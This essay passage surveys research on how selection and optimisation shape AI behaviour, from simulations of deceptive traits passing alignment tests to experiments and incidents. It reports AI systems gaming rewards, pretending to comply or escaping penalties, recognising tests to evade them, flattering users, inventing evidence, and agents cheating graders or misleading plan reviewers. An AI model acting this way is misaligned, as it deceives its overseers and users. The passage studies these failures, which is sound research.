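Harris's equations follow exact proportions, so they leave out chance. But developers choose among a limited number of models with limited tests, and a harmful trait may spread simply because it came with a model that did well. Jonathan Eicher simulated this in work published in 2026, after describing an earlier version of the simulation in *Evolution of Alignment and Values*.

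In the simulations, a model is a set of 50 "beliefs" from a pool of 3,000. A belief is anything that influences how the model behaves. Each belief has a signal, which is how good it looks on an alignment test, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

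A typical simulation has 300 models and runs for 100 generations. Each of the test's 100 questions activates a random tenth of the beliefs, which is about five of the 50 in any one model. A model's fitness F depends on the signals of the beliefs that the questions activate, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. If β is 5, a model whose fitness is 0.2 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Value has no direct effect on reproduction. Eicher ran the main simulations 50 times at each setting.

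In the simplest version, signal and value follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation ρ between them. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25% when ρ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1. Eicher tried correlations from 0 to 1. Higher ones led to higher true value and fewer deceptive beliefs in the final population, but made almost no difference to the final test scores. A developer who saw only the scores couldn't have told a good test from a useless one. Stronger selection mainly made populations settle faster.

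Even with a correlation of 0.8, different runs ended with different numbers of deceptive beliefs. In this version children are exact copies of their parents, so a successful model passes on all 50 of its beliefs. At that correlation a random founding model has about five deceptive beliefs, give or take two. If its descendants take over, the whole population has those beliefs, and selection can't remove them because every model is the same.

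Eicher also ran simulations with three clusters of beliefs: one benign, one roughly neutral, and one of harmful beliefs that look good on the test. When the harmful cluster started as 10% of the pool, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive.

These two figures measure different things, so they don't show that deception tripled. The neutral cluster's values average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 42% of its beliefs are harmful. More than half of its beliefs also have a positive signal. If the neutral cluster made up 60% of the pool and the benign one 30%, about a quarter of all beliefs, or more, met Eicher's definition of deceptive before selection began. The real rise was therefore probably modest, but it is still a poor result because an alignment test should have made deceptive beliefs rarer.

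Mutation, which occasionally swaps one of a model's beliefs for another, gave selection much more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, it raised the average final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. Although the models with mutation did very well on the test, they didn't benefit people. Their average true value was negative under both the weakest selection (−0.058) and the strongest (−0.083), with only a small difference between the two.

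Eicher then tried changing the test as the models evolved, with 53 runs of each version:

- Aiming the questions at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 and had no significant effect on test scores.
- Gradually making evaluators better at telling good beliefs from bad ones cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered test scores by 0.101, and the gain in true value fell just short of statistical significance.
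- Doing both, with mutation as well, raised true value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points. Test scores were about the same as in the unmodified simulation.

Eicher's explanation is that mutation supplies new beliefs, updated questions create selection pressure against the harmful ones, and better evaluators direct that pressure correctly. This is plausible, but Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so the updated questions may have contributed little.

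The finding that test scores didn't fall also depends on the baseline, which was an unmodified simulation without mutation. Mutation alone raised scores by 0.150, and the combination scored about 0.156 lower than mutation alone. Real developers can already change their models, so a company that adopted better tests might well fall behind a rival that didn't, at least on the old kind of score. Hendrycks worries about this competitive pressure.

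Both improvements to the test also assume that evaluators can find out which beliefs are harmful, which is the hardest part in practice. In the simulations, beliefs don't interact, all evaluators apply the same standard, and no model changes its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. Eicher's numbers come from artificial populations, so they can't be used to estimate how common deception will be in real AI systems. The simulations also let a model's good beliefs make up for its bad ones, so they leave out the kind of catastrophic harm that overturned Harris's reassuring result.

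## When competition can favour AI that helps people

Neither Harris nor Eicher modelled how AI changes the people who select it. AI may leave those people richer or poorer, and more or less able to keep it running. Samuel Butler thought in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depend on them. Lo and Zhao, who study finance at MIT, worked out when competition among AIs would prove him right.

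### Lineages that fail together

Lo and Zhao divide AI into instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts between three months and a year. In each cycle, an instance either spends all its earnings on making more copies or gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as public health work. A lineage's policy is the share f of its instances that help.

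Instances of one lineage also tend to fail together. A flaw in the shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can stop them all at once. Each cycle has a probability p of such a shock, after which people must restore an instance before it can be copied again. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their support, and 0.5 is no better than chance. People can also reward instances in normal cycles, with the same accuracy. The reward is a fraction B of what an unhelpful instance normally earns.

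### Why being useful is not enough

If one of a hundred AI lineages spends a tenth of its earnings on public health, people live longer and get better at repairing data centres. All hundred lineages benefit but only one pays, so it falls behind the others. Lo and Zhao prove that if people support helpful and unhelpful AIs equally, selection eliminates helpfulness, however much AI as a whole depends on people. Butler overlooked this because he wrote about machines as if they had a single common interest.

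Helpfulness can win if people direct their support. Selection favours a lineage whose instances always help when s is above one half and

rB ≥ c

where r = 2s − 1, the difference between the chance of a reward for a helpful instance and for an unhelpful one. If helping costs 10% of earnings and people judge correctly 90% of the time, r is 0.8, and a reward worth 12.5% of normal earnings is enough.

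This looks like Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, rb > c, but the benefit in Hamilton's rule goes to the relative, while B is a payment to the helper. Here r depends on whom people reward, not on ancestry, so it can be close to one between a person and an AI. Hendrycks was right that kinship won't make AIs kind to people, but discerning customers could have the same effect. Boudry and Friederich's domesticated AI is an example, since people recognise its helpfulness and pay enough for it.

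### Helping as insurance

Helpfulness can survive even if people never reward it in normal cycles. It then works like insurance, putting helpful AI at a slight disadvantage most of the time but at an advantage after a shock.

This example compares three lineages over 100 cycles, including two with shocks. It assumes that p = 2%, c = 10%, people judge perfectly, no lineage can restore itself, and each restored instance leaves one copy. The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. The lineage that always helps survives both shocks intact but gives up 10% of its growth in each of the 98 normal cycles. In the third lineage, 20% of instances help, so it gives up only 2% of its growth in each normal cycle but loses four-fifths of its instances in each shock. It finishes about 170 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

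In this simple case, a lineage's long-run growth rate per cycle is

p log(f·h_H) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − fc))

where h_H is the number of copies that a restored instance leaves after a shock, and m is the number that an unhelpful instance leaves in a normal cycle. Growth is fastest when f = p/c, which is 20%. The logarithms are there because growth compounds, so one disastrous cycle can cancel many good ones. Homeowners buy fire insurance for a similar reason, although on average it costs them more than it pays out.

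People make mistakes, and a lineage may have some capacity of its own, h_A, to recover from a shock. The favoured share then becomes

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or zero if the result is negative. The second term is there because people restore some unhelpful instances by mistake, which gives them the insurance for nothing. The third reflects the lineage's ability to restore itself.

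| Accuracy of human support (s) | Self-restoration as a share of human capacity (h_A/h_H) | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 20.4% or more | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 90% | 5% | 2% |
| 90% | 6.3% or more | 0 |
| 85.5% or less | 0 | 0 |

These conditions are hard to meet. People have to judge correctly about six times out of seven to get any help at all, even from AIs that can't recover without them. They also have to judge each AI by its real effect on people. If a company restores whichever assistant sold best, and flattery increases sales, the company could be right well below 85% of the time.

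### Losing the insurance

A lineage can stop needing people by investing in its own backups. At 90% accuracy, a lineage that spends 1% of its earnings on helping people gains 0.08 extra copies per instance after a shock. If spending the same 1% on backups would gain more, selection favours backups alone. The favoured share of helpful behaviour then drops from 8% to zero at once, and the lineage still spends about 0.8% of its earnings, but all of it on backups.

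Growth alone can have the same effect, because a fixed number of engineers must look after more and more AIs. If people judge perfectly and can restore fifty times as many copies per instance as a lineage could restore alone, the favoured share is 18%. It falls to zero if the AI population then grows elevenfold while total human capacity stays the same. That loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human support. If it can't, shocks will cut the AI population back and helpfulness may return. Not all support is diluted this way, since one software patch can repair any number of copies.

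People may also stop judging AIs, because judging takes effort and they can benefit from helpful AI without doing it. In Lo and Zhao's model, some people judge AIs and the rest support them at random. In the worked case, with no self-restoration, 71% of people would have to judge perfectly before selection favoured any helpfulness, or 89% if the judges were right only 90% of the time. When everyone shares the benefits equally, judges always do worse than the rest and eventually disappear. If judges keep some of the benefit, judging can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

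This part of the argument is less worrying than it looks, because Lo and Zhao treat judging as a trait that people inherit. Governments could instead pay for testing AI, as they often do for things that nobody would pay for alone, such as food inspection. But the problem could arise again between countries if each preferred to rely on another's inspectors.

### Penalties and pretence

At present people can do more than withhold support, because they decide which systems to deploy. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that reduces the number of copies an AI leaves if its judges classify it as unhelpful. An AI can accept the penalty, comply by helping, pretend to help, or escape to computers that the judges don't control. Suppose complying reduces an AI's copies by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%, and the judges are wrong 10% of the time. The table shows the number of copies an AI leaves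 under each strategy, as a share of the number an unhelpful AI would leave without the penalty.

| Penalty | Unhelpful | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Competition favours compliance when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that, the judges' mistakes hurt compliant AIs so badly that pretending works better. If the judges were wrong only 5% of the time, even a total ban on AIs classified as unhelpful would favour compliance.

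But if pretending to help takes less effort than helping, no penalty can make compliance the best strategy. That could easily happen with work that is hard to check, such as safety research.

Good behaviour under control is also weak evidence of what will happen after the control ends. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people trained up a mostly helpful AI population and then removed the penalty and the rewards. On average, at least 87% of behaviour was still helpful during the next human generation, or 50 AI cycles. Selection was moving the three populations towards 48%, 38% and 20% helpful behaviour, but typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close. People could be reassured for decades while the AI population slowly got worse, though they would also have a long time to act. Decline can be faster if people support all AIs equally. If helping makes a lineage reproduce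 5% less per cycle, a lineage that always helps shrinks in 50 cycles to about 8% of the size of an unhelpful rival that started equally large.

### How much help people need

Even when selection favours some helpfulness, it may not be enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao write human population growth as

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γ is growth without AI, and Λ is AI's influence, which increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. β₊ is the good that helpful behaviour does, and β₋ is the harm that unhelpful behaviour does. If AI's influence has no limit and AI can outgrow people without their support, the human population survives only if f is greater than β₋/(β₊ + β₋). If the good and the harm are equal, more than half of AI behaviour must be helpful. The 20% in the worked case would be enough only if the good were more than four times as large as the harm.

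Lo and Zhao tested how often selection favours enough help by drawing 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with no rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal earnings raised this to 36%. The results suggest that paying for help in normal times matters much more than repairing helpful AIs after a disaster, but the percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows the real values.

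Chance can decide the outcome when people's capacity to restore AIs grows with their numbers. Of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, 52% reached the necessary level of helpfulness within ten human generations. In one of those that did, five early shocks held AI back long enough for the human population to grow. In another simulation, with only one early shock, AI became abundant too soon and people died out.

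Even mostly unhelpful AI is safer in one respect if it can't restore itself. When it harms people, they become less able to repair it, and the next shock reduces its numbers. In Lo and Zhao's simulation, both populations fell and recovered. Butler was therefore partly right, since complete dependence would stop AI from wiping people out, although AI could still do them a great deal of harm.

### Copies that act alike

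The insurance result requires instances of one lineage to choose independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies of the same model often respond similarly to similar situations. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage make the same choice. Selection then favours lineages that always help or never do. In the worked case, where a lineage can't restore itself, people would have to judge correctly more than 99.4% of the time for selection to favour helping. Even if people always judged correctly, selection would favour not helping once a lineage's capacity to restore itself exceeded about 0.6% of human capacity. If commercial AI is closer to this extreme, insurance hardly favours helping.

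Another weakness is that a lineage in the model passes on a probability of helping and can't change it when circumstances change. A capable AI might help only when it expects a failure or thinks people are watching, which would secure their support with less effort. Lo and Zhao compare faster kinds of change in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), including learned improvements that later models inherit and search that the AI directs. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), they and Brennan study how selection and learning shape an agent's choice between completing its task and obeying rules of conduct. Faster adaptation could spread helpfulness sooner where people reward it accurately, but it could just as easily spread pretence where they don't.

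The equation for human growth doesn't explain how AI affects people. Lo and Zhao assume that any activity that isn't helpful is harmful, and their prediction of human decline depends heavily on that assumption. But an AI that spread by selling accounting software might do people no harm. Population is also a poor measure of welfare, as the low birth rates of rich countries show.

Nobody has good data on p, the chance of a failure that would wipe out a lineage unless something restored it. If such failures happened in one cycle in a thousand instead of one in fifty, the favoured share in the best case would fall from 20% to 1%. More reliable AI would therefore need the insurance less.

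### Bargaining with a stronger partner

Dependence may fail to protect people even if AIs don't compete with each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Each party can expect at least what it would get without an agreement. For people, that may be less than they had before AI existed, because they could lose land or energy to AI if bargaining broke down. A peaceful agreement can therefore leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

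Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, people then need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before. An AI that cares nothing for people gains from leaving them that fifth only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. Once it can produce more than 80% as much without people, this incentive no longer protects their old standard of living. They would need some other protection, such as the power to inflict heavy losses on the AI, or an AI that cared about them.

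Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but allows that this might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. The simulations in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) are more hopeful. In them, people and AI reach a stable, mutually beneficial relationship under moderate governance, while too little can lead to domination and too much can suppress development. But Chakraborty builds governance into the equations as a stabilising force, whereas Lo and Zhao ask the harder question of whether people would keep paying for it.

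### A joint individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) suggests a more radical possibility, in which people and AI stop being separate competitors. Complex cells arose when two kinds of microbe merged and began to reproduce as one. Rainey argues that something similar could happen if every child received an AI copied from the ones its parents had used. The pairs of people and their AIs would then meet Lewontin's conditions.

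Rainey describes an experiment in which selection on groups overrode competition within them. Two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, grew together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters used half the wells to start the next 60. When they picked wells at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every well within 35 rounds. When they picked the wells with the most even mixture, which looked yellow, both strains survived.

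Inheritance of this kind would deal with the problem of shared benefits. An AI that helped its family raise children would be copied along with them, while rival AIs would gain nothing, and nobody would have to judge which AIs were helpful. But selection between families would be slow. Lo and Zhao estimate that AI goes through 25 to 120 cycles in one human generation, which leaves plenty of time for selection among AIs to work against selection between families. A company can also replace the assistants of millions of families with a single update. And an AI selected for the number of children in its family might not make the family any happier.

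A joint individual could be stable and still be bad for people. The mitochondrion was once one of the two microbes that formed the complex cell. It now supplies the cell's energy, but it has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Michael Hochberg, who wrote about the idea with Rainey in 2025, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because members of earlier mergers also lost autonomy but formed more stable kinds of organisation.

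A stable combination of people and AI could still be bad for the people in it if they had lost control. Rainey thinks businesses might already be suited to such a transition. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI, the firm could copy the AI into new branches and hire people to work with it. Competition would favour the combinations of AI and workers that copied themselves most reliably, and people would keep their jobs by fitting in with the AI's decisions. The firm would need workers, but it could treat any one of them badly as long as others were available.

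## What experiments and incidents show about AI optimised for success

Equations can show how measured success might diverge from intended value, but not how often it does. Researchers have tested this on systems ranging from simulated creatures to commercial chatbots. Many of the systems drifted, meaning optimisation raised their scores but made them serve people worse. In a few experiments, both the score and the value to people improved.

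### Digital organisms

Researchers have evolved programs inside computers for decades, by copying them with random changes and keeping some of the copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of results that surprised the people running the experiments. Many of these experiments were small breeder scenarios, in which a researcher had written a fitness function, a formula that scores each program and so determines which ones reproduce.

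In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and defined fitness as average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and stiff and fell over, which was a fast way to move. In another experiment, engineers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and scored each version on whether the numbers in its output were in order. The winning version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

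Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying until the test was over.

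Ofria then varied the inputs so that the organisms couldn't recognise the test. They evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then outpace their rivals. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

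Ofria's cull favoured organisms that could evade it, which is close to what Müller and colleagues fear would happen if people hunted down unauthorised copies of an AI. But Ofria's organisms could copy themselves from the start, and he controlled their whole world, so he could keep changing the rules until the cull worked.

The collection can't show how common such failures are, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, received 90 and published the best. They still think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. Researchers could usually close the gap once they noticed it, often by changing the fitness function.

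### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment very similar to Hubinger and colleagues' thought experiment about training, the maze with red doors. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

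They call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in a new setting and behaves there more as if it were pursuing some other goal than as if it were pursuing none, so an agent that simply falls into the lava doesn't count.

A second game is closer to the human case. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. In the test there were two keys for every chest, but the agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it didn't need them all. Langosco and colleagues compare this to people caring about food and love rather than how many descendants they have.

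The CoinRun result has held up, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a successful replication. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the higher score doesn't show that the trained agent was usually aiming for the coin. It may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava on its way to the right.

The remedy required surprisingly little change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of them, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In the 2022 replication, an agent trained with the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that came to pursue the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels, although it received no reward information there.

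Developers can train an AI in situations where the intended goal and the things that usually accompany it occur separately, whereas natural selection could not have raised some of our ancestors among plentiful chocolate to prepare them for it. But developers have to think of the ambiguity first. That is harder for a general-purpose assistant, which may have learned to pursue thousands of things that happened to go with a high score, than for CoinRun, where the only candidates are the coin and the end of the level. Language models do have one advantage, which is that they already have concepts such as "coin" when this training starts, while the CoinRun agents had none.

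### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two statements for the same election candidate, or two posts about the same news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

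The study used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and tested them on 1,024 new products, candidates and stories. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the version with comments. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
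|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. Populist language in election statements also became more common, though a populist statement isn't necessarily false.

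Some of the other changes are less impressive than they sound. El and Zou report a 14% rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches, but that is only about three more pitches in 1,024. They ran the check three times on each model, and in two of the three runs the figure was 2.54% both before and after training. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, contrary to the bargain in the paper's title, in which models gain popularity by giving up accuracy.

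El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by life stories. The trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The effect of competition on honesty therefore depends partly on the audience.

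In at least one case, real people shared the simulated customers' preference, choosing the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This shows that the gain in sales appeal was real, but the participants weren't checking whether the descriptions were true.

This experiment is better evidence about training than about evolution among competing AIs, because no model displaced another or left copies. El and Zou trained each model on its own successful messages and compared it with the untrained version, so some of the change could have come from the extra training itself rather than the audience's preferences. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled for this in their simulated market by including a version with random selection.

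### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied real audiences on a much larger scale. In its experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom reported their political opinions before and after talking to a chatbot. One method of making the chatbots more persuasive was to generate at least twelve possible replies at every turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. For open models, this increased the effect on people's opinions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

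The method did not change the chatbot's weights, so it is a simple case of selecting among variants by measured success. A different method, which trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 points but had no significant effect on persuasion. Learning from successful examples can therefore improve honesty without increasing success.

The AI tended to be more persuasive when it made more factual claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across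 all conditions. That is roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one, and three times as many true ones.

If falsehood is a by-product, developers may be able to reduce it without losing much persuasive power. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, gives some support for this. When the AI argued normally, 16.5% of participants who leaned towards a theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 5.7% when it had to argue without facts or reasoned counterarguments. Asking the AI for shorter replies cut the number of claims it made by about a third, with no detectable loss of effect.

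Nobody optimised the AI in that experiment for success. It also had the advantage of arguing for the truth, which a company selling a mediocre phone case doesn't have.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). As well as flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

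OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The failure then got through a second level of selection, in which people choose whether to release a model. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to its testers' unease and released the update.

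OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

This incident supports part of each side's argument. Hendrycks expects the pressure to please customers to override caution, and here it did. Boudry and Friederich expect people to reject AI that behaves badly, and OpenAI did so in less than a week. But flattery is easy to notice once millions of people receive it. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to people who sounded confident might have stayed in use much longer.

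The account is also a company's early assessment of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report what would have happened without the thumbs-up reward, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the flattery came from that reward.

### Prosecutors that invented evidence

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the developers wanted. Lo and Zhao report that many agents in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI worked on the grader instead of the task.

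Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a milder form in detail. They had small language models act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so they could tell when a model invented evidence. Another AI played a juror who started 10% sure of the defendant's guilt. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much that figure rose over three exchanges.

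Before training, the two main models raised the juror's belief by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. Meanwhile, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when the researchers had them sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

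Honest methods could have earned a high reward too. In 8,800 sample arguments, logical argument was among the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror, along with misrepresentation and invented evidence. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could favour whichever ones the model found most easily.

Several obvious remedies failed. Wei and colleagues gave the models a list of forbidden tactics, but the models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden in their written reasoning just before using it. Training the models on honest examples before reinforcement learning helped at first, but much of the benefit wore off during reinforcement learning. Teaching them to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it but hardly changed how they argued.

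Subtracting points for forbidden tactics did work, and it worked best when combined with a list of tactics and honest examples written by a stronger model. With that combination, one model used forbidden tactics 72% less and the other 61% less, while their measured success, the effect on the juror, rose by 31% and 49%.

However, the penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. Without it, the effect on the juror had grown by about 76% and 132%, so a company that cared only about persuasion would still do better by leaving it out. It is also unclear how much the use of forbidden tactics fell, because the same AI judge set the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards. The models may have learned to avoid what that judge could detect.

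### Agents that learn from their own work

Most of these experiments optimised a model once and then tested it. Some newer agents keep changing during use by saving notes on what worked, writing their own tools or training on their own output. These changes can last from one task to the next, so they resemble inheritance within a lineage.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, and that safety fell further as training continued. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar decline in agents whose weights didn't change. These agents saved their experiences from harmless tasks, and when they consulted them later, they behaved less safely in high-stakes situations. The paper attributes this to experience that was mostly about completing tasks. An agent whose notes describe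 only completed tasks has little to remind it that it can refuse.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes one way rule-breaking can spread through a group of AI agents. In its test environments, an agent that broke a rule and got a high reward became more likely to break it again, and other agents could copy the behaviour. This is one of the few experiments that bear directly on the competition analogy, because a behaviour became more common across a population. However, it spread by imitation, not because the rule-breaking agents left more copies of themselves.

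*SEABench* (2026) criticises part of this research for comparing agents before and after they change without establishing that the changes caused the later failures. Language models give different answers on different attempts, so some failures may be due to chance. Researchers could test whether a saved note or tool caused a failure by removing it and rerunning the same task many times. If the failure disappeared, the note or tool would be the likely cause.

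### Ten failures that optimisation reduced

If optimising the wrong measure makes AI worse, a better measure should make it safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods, tried them on small open models and kept improving the methods that scored best.

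For each kind of behaviour, the score came from three to five separate tests. On each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, a model that improved from 60% to 80% honest answers would have achieved half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that scored 60% on two tests and zero on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by doing well on the easy tests and neglecting a hard one. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

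For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents never saw. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost all the behaviours in longer conversations with an automated auditor. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. This is good evidence that optimising for a score doesn't inevitably cause drift, and that using several different measures is much safer than using one.

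Claude Sonnet 5 later did the same kind of work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. If this approach keeps working, each generation of AI could help correct the next, which has no equivalent in natural selection.

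The agents were also working for a score, and some of them cheated. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent submitted the same method again in the hope of a luckier result. In others, agents designed training data to imitate a test or tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers had put a lot of work into preventing and detecting it.

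Chen and colleagues chose failures that people already knew how to measure. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the results from Wei and colleagues' prosecutors suggest that they might not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the broader concern that, when research is hard for people to judge, automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that a model was safe. This could happen even if none of the AIs was trying to deceive anyone.

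### Drift, selfishness and survival

These results are mainly evidence about drift. GPT-4o's flattery may count as selfish on Hendrycks's broad definition, because users' approval helped get the update released. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to get it released, and OpenAI withdrew the update a few days later because of the flattery.

Ofria's organisms are a much clearer case of selfish replication, but they were selected for copying themselves. The prosecutors were rewarded for persuading a juror, and they became dishonest without becoming more inclined to copy themselves, as far as anyone could tell. *Alignment Tipping Process* calls its agents' strategies "self-interested", but it uses the term for breaking rules to get a higher reward. AI systems seem to drift toward whatever the measure rewards, so even if rewarding salesmanship can make an AI dishonest,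 that is not evidence that it will make the AI want to spread.

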